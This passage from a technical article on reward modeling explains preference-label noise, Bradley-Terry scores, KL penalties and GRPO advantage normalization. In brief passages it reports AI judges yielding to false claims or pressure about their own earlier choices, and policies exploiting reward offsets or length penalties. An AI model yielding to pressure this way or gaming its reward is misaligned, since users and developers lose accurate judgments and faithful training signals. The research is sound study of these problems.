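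The 50 people failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of their swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

This doesn't mean that 91 percent of preferences are meaningless, because people may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they just picked, particularly when only one is still on the screen. Anyone who noticed a swap but didn't mention it counted as having missed it, and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment didn't collect ratings, so it can't show that they would be safer. It does show that a written justification is poor evidence that a label records what the person chose. Participants agreed with the dataset's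 existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, which is a more direct sign of weak labels.

AI judges can be misled about their own choices, so using them isn't a simple fix. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always objected, but some of them relied on their earlier explanation to do so. Without that explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent. When Wu reported a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time.

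Wu then trained two reward models on a public set of comparisons after swapping some of the labels. The preferred answer's average lead in score halved at 16 percent wrong labels for the smaller model and at 33 percent for the larger. Accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped.

In the Bradley-Terry model, random labeling errors shrink the difference between two answers' rewards long before they reverse it. If people prefer one answer 90 percent of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Randomly swapping 20 percent of the labels reduces its win rate to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent, and its lead to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05.

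Errors do much more damage when they are concentrated on close pairs. Reversing the preference in the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest leads nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing it in the 30 percent with the largest leads left the signal mostly intact. This is worrying because judges are least consistent on close pairs. A developer who checks only accuracy could also miss moderate damage from random errors.

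### What each format protects against

Comparisons are better when many people with different standards each judge a few answers. They also suit AI judges choosing between ordinary answers, if the developer shows the judge each pair in both orders. Ratings are safer when an answer may have been written to impress the judge, as can happen when a policy trains against that judge. Unlike comparisons, ratings also show when both answers are bad.

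The evidence that comparisons make judges more vulnerable to style than ratings do comes from AI judges. For people, there are only hints, such as the explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected. An experiment could test this by asking human labelers for both ratings and comparisons of the restyled answers that Tripathi and colleagues used.

Until then, it makes sense to have judges assess each answer alone against a written guide, then compare the answers, and to keep both records. If the two records conflict for a pair, the developer can send that pair to another judge before training on it.

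## What does a reward model learn about scale from comparisons?

A standard reward model gives every answer its own score, although the judges recorded only which of two answers was better. Their choices give some information about how much better, since people agree more often when the difference is large. But comparisons don't determine where zero is on the scale, and the size of its unit depends on how carefully the judges worked.

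### How choices become scores

With two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance that a judge prefers A to B as e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is an answer's score. Lambert divides the top and bottom of this fraction by e^r(A), which leaves only the gap between the scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts a 50 percent chance that either one is preferred. A gap of 1 between the scores raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 percent.

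Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice:

loss = ln(1 + e^−(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer))

Suppose two answers score 8 and 6. The loss is 0.13 if the judge chose the answer scoring 8 and 2.13 if the judge chose the other. Scores of 108 and 106 give the same losses. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 50 from the score of every answer to another would not change the total loss, because no comparison contains answers to both prompts.

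Scores for different prompts therefore have no common zero. If an answer about taxes scores 8 and a poem scores 5, the judgments don't imply that the tax answer is a better response to its prompt than the poem is to its own. A trained network still gives each prompt's scores some overall level, but that level comes from the network's starting weights and how it generalizes.

Statisticians describe the same problem in terms of links between items. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), comparisons determine a set of scores if they connect all the items, directly or through a chain, and the analyst adds a constraint, such as making the scores sum to zero. Chatbot leaderboards easily meet the first condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite one with 130 models and an average of more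 than 26,000 matches per model. In reward modeling, by contrast, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, and answers to different prompts are never compared.

Sun, Shen and Ton see no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts could link the separate scales, leaving one arbitrary constant instead of one per prompt. But the judge would then have to answer harder questions, such as whether a poem is better as a poem than a tax answer is as a tax answer.

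### The unit comes from the judges' errors

Suppose a judge's impression of each answer is its true quality plus a random error, and the judge picks the answer that made the better impression. If the difference between the errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with spread s, then

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality gap / s))

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the spread of judges' errors is 1. The reward model therefore learns the true quality gap divided by that spread. A learned gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73 percent preference, could equally come from a true gap of 0.5 assessed by careful judges with an error spread of 0.5 or a true gap of 4 assessed by careless judges with an error spread of 4.

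*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that are weighted sums. Multiplying the weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to 1, which sets the unit by convention.

The unit can also vary within one dataset. If judges find proofs easier to assess than poems, the spread might be 0.5 for proofs and 2 for poems. A true quality gap of 2 would then become a learned gap of 4 between two proofs but only 1 between two poems.

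Large gaps are hard to measure. A rise from 73 to 73.5 percent agreement corresponds to an increase of only 0.03 in the gap, while a rise from 99 to 99.5 percent corresponds to an increase of 0.7. Sun, Shen and Ton conclude that developers should compare answers of fairly similar quality. If all the judges agree, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The same is true of a pair with only one recorded judgment, so its final gap depends on what the network learned from similar pairs and on when training stops. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

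### What the KL penalty does with the scores

The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has a simple form. For each answer to a prompt,

new probability = old probability × e^(score/β) / Z

where β is the weight of the penalty and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score changes the top of the fraction and Z by the same factor, so the missing zero does no harm to this ideal policy, even if every prompt has a different offset. It can still cause trouble when a training algorithm compares scores across prompts, and the policy may then exploit the offsets.

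The unit does matter, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers. With a score gap of 1 and β at 1, the trained policy writes the better one 73 percent of the time, exactly as often as judges prefer it. With doubled scores, the policy writes it 88 percent of the time.

So how careful the judges are affects how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. If their errors double in size, the learned gap falls from 1 to 0.5 and the policy writes the better answer only 62 percent of the time. A developer who hires more careful judges and keeps the same β will get a policy that moves further from the starting model. Adjusting β can correct this if the unit is the same for every topic, but not if it varies. In the proofs and poems example, a β of 1 would multiply the odds of the better answer by 55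 for the proofs and 2.7 for the poems, although the true quality gaps are equal.

Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough if a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores matters too. Scores of 8, 7.9 and 4 have the same order as 8, 6 and 4, but with β at 1, the odds of the first answer over the second rise by a factor of 1.1 with the first set of scores and 7.4 with the second.

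Gaps also matter when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between an action that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe and one that is reliably mediocre. The right choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is.

### When judges differ in ways nobody recorded

The derivation so far assumes that each answer has one true quality, which judges perceive with error. Real judges also want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of the chatbot's users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students,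 but the information is very valuable to the poorer students. Here the hidden context is the student's income.

"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that with hidden context, the learned scores rank answers by their average chance of being preferred to the other answers. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. The result assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is compared equally often.

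An answer's score can depend on which alternatives it was compared with during data collection. Suppose 60 percent of judges are richer students who prefer an answer that leaves out a grant, and 40 percent are poorer students who prefer one that explains it. The developer may also include a clumsier version of either answer. Every student prefers each original to its clumsier version, but ranks both versions of their preferred answer above both versions of the other.

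| Answers in the dataset | Average win rate without the grant | Average win rate with the grant | Learned lead of the answer without the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two originals | 60% | 40% | +0.41 |
| Plus a clumsy answer with the grant | 60% | 70% | −0.31 |
| Plus a clumsy answer without the grant | 80% | 40% | +1.24 |

The judges and their votes between the two original answers are the same in every row. Yet adding a clumsy answer about the grant reverses the reward model's ranking of the original two, because the good answer about the grant always beats the clumsy one. The model then predicts that 58 percent of people prefer the good grant answer to the other original, when only 40 percent do.

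A standard reward model scores each answer alone, but its scores reflect the comparisons it learned from. For example, if a starting model writes many clumsy answers of one kind, the good answers of that kind get a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned order matches the order of average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant example breaks this condition because people differ far more about the grant than about other content. No method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Averaging ratings could recover it if everyone used the scale the same way, but the researchers point out that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

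They tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgment, without labels to distinguish them, preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The rate was 4 percent for a model trained only on judgments of harm, but that model was useless for judging helpfulness.

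Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer and use a value near the bottom as the reward. One version of this method reduced the rate to 13 percent, with an accuracy on helpfulness of 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. The method lowers the reward for answers that judges disagree about, but it doesn't identify what each group of judges wanted.

### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

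Researchers also use reward models to train robots and game-playing programs, whose behavior consists of many steps. Judges watch two short segments of behavior and pick the better one. Researchers usually assume that judges prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that judges instead prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible decisions.

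A driving game shows the difference. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. The car starts ten moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 40.

| Segment | Sum of rewards in the segment | Best total still possible afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves toward the goal | −2 | 42 | 40 − (−2 + 42) = 0 |
| Two moves away, collecting a coin | −1 | 38 | 40 − (−1 + 38) = 3 |

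A judge who adds up the rewards should prefer the detour 73 percent of the time, while one who responds to regret should prefer the direct route 95 percent of the time.

Regret is the negative of an advantage whose baseline is the best available decision. If people judge by regret, a high score means that an action was close to the best one available, even in a hopeless situation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 work found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and that assuming regret led to better learned rewards.

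For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two theories make the same predictions. If the best possible answer is worth 10, answers worth 8 and 6 have regrets of 2 and 4, so the gap between them is 2 whether it is measured in reward or regret. Reward and negative regret differ only by the value of the best answer, which is constant for each prompt and can't be learned from comparisons. A developer can therefore read the learned score as a reward or as an advantage. The theories make different predictions for long conversations and for agents that take many steps.

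Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could steer people toward either way of judging. They taught people the point values in a delivery game, so the true rewards were known, and then had them compare routes. The table covers the experiments in which every move had a predictable result.

| Intervention | People per group | Moved choices toward summed reward? | Moved choices toward regret? |
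|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's sum or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups were asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. The failure in the third row may be due to fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. There was also less room for change, because people's untrained choices in that game already fitted regret quite well.

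Most of the interventions also led to better learned rewards. The clearest exception was teaching people to add up rewards, after which the summed-reward method did comparatively badly. The later experiments were small, and judges of essays have no points to add up. Still, the wording of a question is easy to change, and a developer who trains agents should decide whether judges will assess the result or the decisions that led to it.

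### Measuring the strength of a preference

Developers can add information about how much better one answer is, most simply with a margin. Lambert describes the one Meta used for Llama 2. If judges gave the chosen answer a 5 and the rejected one a 2, the margin is 3, and training subtracts it from the gap between the reward model's scores before calculating the loss. A gap of 1 then gives a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.31, which pushes the two scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as the training data grew.

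Ties are evidence that the gap between two scores is small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each option, so the loss on a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. A developer who discards ties loses this evidence. But neither ties nor margins determine where zero falls on the scale, because two answers can tie whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

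Response times are another source, because people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a standard model of quick decisions in which evidence builds up until it reaches a limit for one option or the other. It builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, plus random noise. In their version of the model,

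reward gap = ½ × average choice / average response time

where choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1. Times are most useful when choices are nearly unanimous. Raising the gap from 4 to 6 raises agreement only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent, but it shortens the average response time by almost a third.

They tested this with GPT-2, a small early language model, which had to predict a person's choices from a few earlier ones. With simulated people whose tastes differed from those in the training data, adding response times raised accuracy from 69 to 88 percent. With simulated people like those in training, it lowered accuracy from 93 to 91 percent. They also used records of 42 real people choosing between foods. For people who weren't in the training data, adding response times raised accuracy from 63 to 71 percent when the model was given 16 earlier choices.

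Response times are harder to use with essays, because long answers take longer to read and some people read slowly. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within groups of similar decisions, such as those made by one judge, and use only the order of the times. If a judge picked A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3, training favors a larger reward gap between A and B than between C and D. In simulations, the method matched the standard Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 percent of the data. For language models, the researchers inferred the strength of a preference from agreement among judges instead of response time.

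Neither method recovers a zero point for the rewards of answers, since adding a constant to every reward changes neither the choices nor the response times. *ResponseRank* includes an item with a fixed score of 0, but it marks the point where two answers are equally good. The unit of reward is also partly a matter of convention. The formula fixes the amount of evidence that people need before deciding, and Sun, Xu and Wei absorb any departure from that amount into the unit.

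### Judges that learn from pairs but score answers singly

A language model that compares answers in pairs can need nearly 5,000 comparisons for 100 answers, whereas one that scores each answer alone needs only 100 evaluations, according to the summary of *IRPM* for general readers. Training a model to score answers alone normally requires ratings, which cost more to collect than comparisons. Two methods from 2026 train it on comparisons instead.

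*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan et al., 2026) has the judge write criteria for the prompt, assess one answer and give it a score. During training, the judge does this several times for the chosen answer and several times for the rejected one, without seeing them together. An assessment of the chosen answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and an assessment of the rejected answer earns one if its score is below the chosen answer's average. Suppose the chosen answer's scores average 7.1 and the rejected answer's average 5.2. A score of 8.2 for the chosen answer earns a reward, but a 4.3 does not. For the rejected answer, a 4 earns a reward, but a 7.2 does not.

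The table compares this judge with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. Both start from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The table shows their scores on two sets of answer pairs, where a higher score means the model identified the better answer more often.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench, all pairs | RM-Bench, hardest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
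| Bradley-Terry model | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |

PaTaRM's lead on RM-Bench is valuable because the benchmark tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content and ignore differences in style. But the lead isn't evidence that PaTaRM's scores are more absolute. Both PaTaRM and the Bradley-Terry model score answers one at a time, and the lead could come from PaTaRM writing out criteria and reasons before scoring, which the Bradley-Terry model can't do.

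Jian and colleagues also used each judge to pick the best of eight answers. When a small model wrote the answers, PaTaRM's picks beat a reference model's answers 20 percent of the time on the AlpacaEval test, compared with 15 percent for the Bradley-Terry model's picks and 14 percent for random picks. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, the two judges' picks had practically equal win rates of about 60 percent.

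Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *IRPM*. In one version, the reward for an assessment depends on how its score compares with every score that the judge gave the other answer. On three benchmarks, their judge did better than earlier judges that score one answer at a time, by an average of 2.8 percent, and came close to leading pairwise judges. They trained it on about 21,000 pairs after removing those where people had only a slight preference, so it had little direct training on close calls.

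Song and colleagues describe the resulting scores as comparable across sets of candidates, and they are in the sense that an answer's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. But the training rewards in both methods depend only on how the scores for two answers to the same prompt compare. If the judge added 1 to every score for a prompt, and the scale had room, its reward would stay the same. The judge's standard for a 7 therefore comes from the language model's earlier training and the written criteria, and the comparisons don't test whether that standard is sensible.

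### What would fix the zero

A true zero would be a score that means the same thing for every prompt, such as the point where an answer is no better than no answer. None of these methods recovers a true zero from comparisons between answers, so the developer has to add another kind of judgment, for example by training on ratings as well as comparisons.

A developer could also include a blank reply among the answers to every prompt. Suppose three answers score 8, 6 and 4, and judges prefer them to a blank reply 95, 73 and 27 percent of the time. The blank reply then scores 5. Setting its score to 0 shifts the answers' scores to 3, 1 and −1, so the last answer is worse than a blank reply. These scores would still be in units of the judges' errors, but the developer could tell a prompt with three good answers from one with three bad ones.

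## What do training algorithms do to the size of a reward?

Even if a reward model had a true zero, most current training algorithms would remove it. They subtract a baseline from each answer's reward, and many then divide the result by the spread of the rewards. Subtracting a baseline is normally harmless, but dividing by the spread changes how much the policy learns from each prompt. Even the subtraction can train the policy toward the wrong goal when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group.

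### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless

After the policy writes an answer, the simplest algorithm changes the policy's parameters by

reward × the direction that makes this answer more likely

Suppose the policy answers a prompt with A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores A at 8 and B at 6. The policy's only parameter is the logarithm of the odds of A over B. For this parameter, the direction is +0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

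| Baseline | Change after writing A | Change after writing B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 0.2 = +1.6 | 6 × (−0.8) = −4.8 | +0.32 |
| 7 | 1 × 0.2 = +0.2 | (−1) × (−0.8) = +0.8 | +0.32 |

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average change the same because the two directions cancel when weighted by how often the policy writes each answer: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The baseline multiplies this sum, so it contributes nothing. The same holds for any number of answers, since their probabilities add up to 1. The only condition is that the baseline does not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from.

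The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Without one, writing B makes B more likely, although B is the worse answer, and only the average update over many answers favors A. With a baseline of 7, both answers push the policy toward A.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline and so avoids training a second network to predict scores. That average includes the score of the answer being evaluated. Bay and Yearick show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) that this only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which is 7/8 for eight answers.

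### Dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting a baseline cancels any constant added to every reward, but the scale of the rewards still affects training. DeepMind's 2015 system for playing Atari games limited this effect by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, so a pellet worth 10 points in Ms. Pac-Man counted as much as a ghost worth 200. PopArt, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, instead normalized the network's prediction targets using their running mean and spread, and adjusted the network's last layer to preserve its existing predictions.

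GRPO rescales within each prompt:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The subtraction removes any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, and the division removes any positive factor multiplying them, so neither changes the advantage. It therefore no longer matters that scores for a tax question and a poem have different zero points, or that judges' errors give scores for proofs a larger unit than scores for poems.

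The drawback is that the algorithm also loses real differences in the size of rewards. In a group of two answers with different scores, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the scores are 8 and 4 or 6.01 and 6.

A developer can't make hard prompts count for more by multiplying their rewards, because the division cancels the multiplication. *ExpThink* (2026) instead divides by the number of correct answers in the group, so a prompt that the policy solves once in eight tries produces a larger update than one that it solves four times.

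### Which prompts gain from the division?

The effect is easiest to see with pass/fail rewards, such as those for math answers that a program can check. Suppose the policy generates eight answers, and each earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

| Passes out of 8 | Each pass, with division | Each failure, with division | Each pass, without division | Each failure, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
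| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

If one of eight responses passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by the standard deviation roughly triples every advantage. If four pass, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division only doubles them. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shifts weight toward prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

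Two accounts of the division's effect seem to conflict. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that the division gives very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than prompts with a pass rate near one half. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that the update is still largest for prompts of medium difficulty, even with the division.

Bay and Yearick's formula reconciles them. For pass/fail rewards, the update from one prompt is

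standard deviation × (average direction of the passing answers − average direction of the failing ones)

Without the division, the standard deviation in this formula is squared. Leaving the directions aside, the update from a group with one pass is then 44 percent as large as that from an evenly split group with four passes. With the division, the figure is 66 percent. The one-pass group's update is still smaller, despite the large advantage of +2.65 in the table, because only one answer gets that advantage.

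Bay and Yearick explain that the division also changes what training maximizes. Without it, training maximizes the average pass rate. With it, and with large groups, training maximizes the average of 2 × arcsin(√pass rate), a formula statisticians use to even out the noise in percentages. On that scale, an improvement from 5 to 15 percent counts 1.7 times as much as one from 45 to 55 percent.

One estimate of the size of the shift used Llama-3.1-8B's pass rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. Problems with a pass rate below 10 or above 90 percent would receive 13.9 percent of the total update without division and 24.7 percent with it. But that estimate assumes very large groups of answers. In a simulation with eight answers per prompt, the shares were 14.3 percent without division and 17.0 percent with it, because small groups on such problems often contain only correct or only wrong answers,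 which leaves no contrast between them.

In the same simulation, the initially hardest quarter of prompts reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Part of this gap may come from step size, since the standard deviation of pass/fail scores is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so unlike in a language model, progress on one prompt could not help or hurt another.

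*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the division as a bias and proposes Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which omits it. Whether the division is a bias depends on the goal. A developer who cares about the average pass rate should drop it, while one who wants progress on the hardest problems has some reason to keep it.

The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. This second rescaling is harder to defend, and Dr. GRPO removes it too. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, one with 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) is penalized 0.01 per token, and one with 1,000 tokens only 0.001. The policy can then learn to write longer answers when it is wrong.

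### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers get the same score, every distance from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The advantage is zero whether the answers are all perfect or all hopeless, even if the perfect ones get a higher reward.

Such groups are common. If the policy passes a prompt with probability p, the chance that G answers all pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, this is under 1 percent for a prompt that the policy passes half the time and 66 percent for one that it passes 5 percent of the time. For the problems that Bay and Yearick studied, 44 percent of groups of eight and 17 percent of groups of 64 would contain only passes or only failures. A method called DAPO discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them, which avoids wasted updates but requires extra computation.

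*From Absolute to Relative* tried GRPO with a fixed baseline of 0.5, so that every answer in an all-correct group got +0.5 and every answer in an all-wrong group got −0.5. This clearly hurt performance, with accuracy falling late in training. By the baseline argument, this may be because a fixed baseline adds only noise on prompts that the policy always passes, where the average update is zero whatever the baseline. Each update makes the correct answers that the policy happened to write more likely and other correct answers less likely.

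In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to learn from such prompts. They trained two small models on 4,300 mathematics problems for which all eight of the model's initial answers were correct. In one method, they told the model to write wrong solutions and put two of these in each all-correct group. In another, called zero-padding, they treated the group as if it contained two or three extra answers with a score of 0, which gave every real answer a positive advantage. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

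| Training method | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two real wrong answers added | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Two imaginary zeros added | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three imaginary zeros added | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Adding real wrong answers, which give the policy something specific to avoid, improved on ordinary GRPO by 9.0 and 6.4 percent. Zero-padding, which merely credits every correct answer, isn't reliably useful, since it helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one.

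In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) subtract the average reward of earlier answers for users with similar tastes, rather than a fixed number, then divide by the standard deviation of those earlier rewards. Eight equally good answers can then all get a positive advantage if their reward is above that average. When a model had to pick a user's next film from four options, the method raised its accuracy from 63.8 to 65.8 percent.

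Rewards with several parts cause the opposite problem, because a group that should give no training signal still gives one. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when all the answers are right or all are wrong, side rewards such as a bonus for brevity determine the advantages. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, and the four short ones earn a bonus of 0.1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. These are the same advantages that right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group. Without dividing by the standard deviation, they would be only +0.05 and −0.05.

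### The bias that remains in small groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the groups that do contribute to learning, those with at least one pass and one failure. If the policy passes a prompt 5 percent of the time, about two thirds of that prompt's groups of eight contain no pass. The remaining third contain about 1.2 passes on average, so their mean score is 15 percent, three times the true pass rate. Advantages measured from this inflated baseline are too low on average. On easy prompts, the baseline is too low and the advantages are too high on average.

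They prove that this holds for every pass rate except one half, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the problem. They conclude that the policy learns too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones.

That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports. As they acknowledge, the group mean is correct on average over all groups, including the silent ones. The average update for GRPO without the division is therefore correct except for the factor of 7/8. The advantages in mixed groups look wrong only because the calculation leaves out the silent groups, which are two thirds of the total. If a developer redrew this prompt's answers until a mixed group appeared, the prompt would count about three times as much.

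Their remedy tracks the policy's pass rate over earlier batches and gives more weight to prompts that are hard for the current policy. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. This is good evidence that emphasizing hard prompts can help, but it doesn't show that the ordinary average update was biased against those prompts.

The division does bias updates when groups are small. Bay and Yearick calculate that for a prompt with a 5 percent pass rate, the average update from groups of eight is only 54 percent as large as it would be from very large groups. For a prompt with a 50 percent pass rate, it is 93 percent as large. Reaching 95 percent takes groups of 69 answers for the first prompt and 11 for the second. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for multi-turn conversations, shows that this kind of error is roughly inversely proportional to group size.

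### Ranks instead of scores

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't protect a group from one extreme score. Suppose a quirk in the reward model gives a fourth answer a score of 40 when the others score 8, 6 and 4. The mean rises to 14.5, so the answer that scored 8 gets an advantage of −0.44 even though it is second best.

*From Absolute to Relative* (January 2026) avoids this by using ranks, in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). For tasks without an automatic check, the reward is

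(lowest rank − this answer's rank) / (lowest rank − 1)

When ranks replace scores in a group of four, the answers get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however far apart their scores are. After GRPO's usual rescaling, the second-ranked answer, which scored 8, gets +0.45. Using ranks limits the damage from a faulty score but doesn't correct it, because the answer with the extreme score still comes first.

When a program can check the answers, RLRR uses the ranks only as a small addition:

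reward = pass/fail score + 0.1 × tanh(lowest rank / this answer's rank − 1)

Tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so the bonus lies between 0 and 0.1. A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so the reward depends mainly on correctness. The formula is meant to boost the top answers, but it hardly separates them in a group of eight, where the first three get bonuses of 0.100, 0.100 and 0.093 and the last gets 0.

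The ranks allow the policy to learn from groups in which every answer is correct. But if an algorithm divides these small bonuses by their standard deviation, the lowest-ranked of eight correct answers gets an advantage of −1.58, a heavier penalty than a wrong answer gets when half the group is correct. RLRR therefore clips the advantages so that a correct answer can't get less than −0.001 and a wrong answer can't get more than +0.001.

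This clipping restores absolute information to a method designed to make rewards relative. In an all-correct group, it nearly eliminates the penalties for worse answers but keeps the positive advantages of better ones, and in an all-wrong group it does the opposite.

A model reads four answers together and ranks them. RLRR then reorders them so that correct answers come before wrong ones and much shorter correct answers come before longer ones. The table compares RLRR with GRPO and DAPO on eight mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of logic puzzle.

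| Model | Method | Mathematics | Logic | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 6,943 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 9,536 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | RLRR, pass/fail plus ranks | 55.4 | 24.8 | 6,484 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | RLRR, ranks only | 55.5 | 18.8 | 6,727 |
| 8 billion parameters | GRPO | 62.9 | 54.3 | 6,567 |
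| 8 billion parameters | DAPO | 64.2 | 63.3 | 5,871 |
| 8 billion parameters | RLRR, pass/fail plus ranks | 65.9 | 64.8 | 5,025 |
| 8 billion parameters | RLRR, ranks only | 64.1 | 61.9 | 5,287 |

RLRR beat GRPO throughout, but two further tests suggest that judgments of quality explain only a small part of the gain. The first test ranked answers at random, except that correct answers stayed above wrong ones. The average score on four benchmarks was 36.3 with GRPO, 37.5 with random ranks and 38.0 with the ranking model. The second test varied the group size. RLRR led by a point with eight answers per prompt, but the two methods tied at 55.4 with 16. Larger groups less often leave GRPO without a training signal, so ranks had less to add.

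On writing tasks, where no program can check the answers, the fairest comparison keeps the reward model fixed and changes only whether its scores are converted to ranks. The conversion raised the overall result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. The new ranking model reached 81.3, so the choice of reward model mattered far more than the use of ranks.

### When answers compete with their own group

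The proof that a baseline is harmless requires that the baseline not depend on the answer being scored. A baseline computed from the other answers' scores meets this condition if each answer is scored separately, but not if the reward depends on the whole group. For example, if developers add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest, to stop the policy from repeating itself, changing one answer changes the others' rewards and therefore the baseline.

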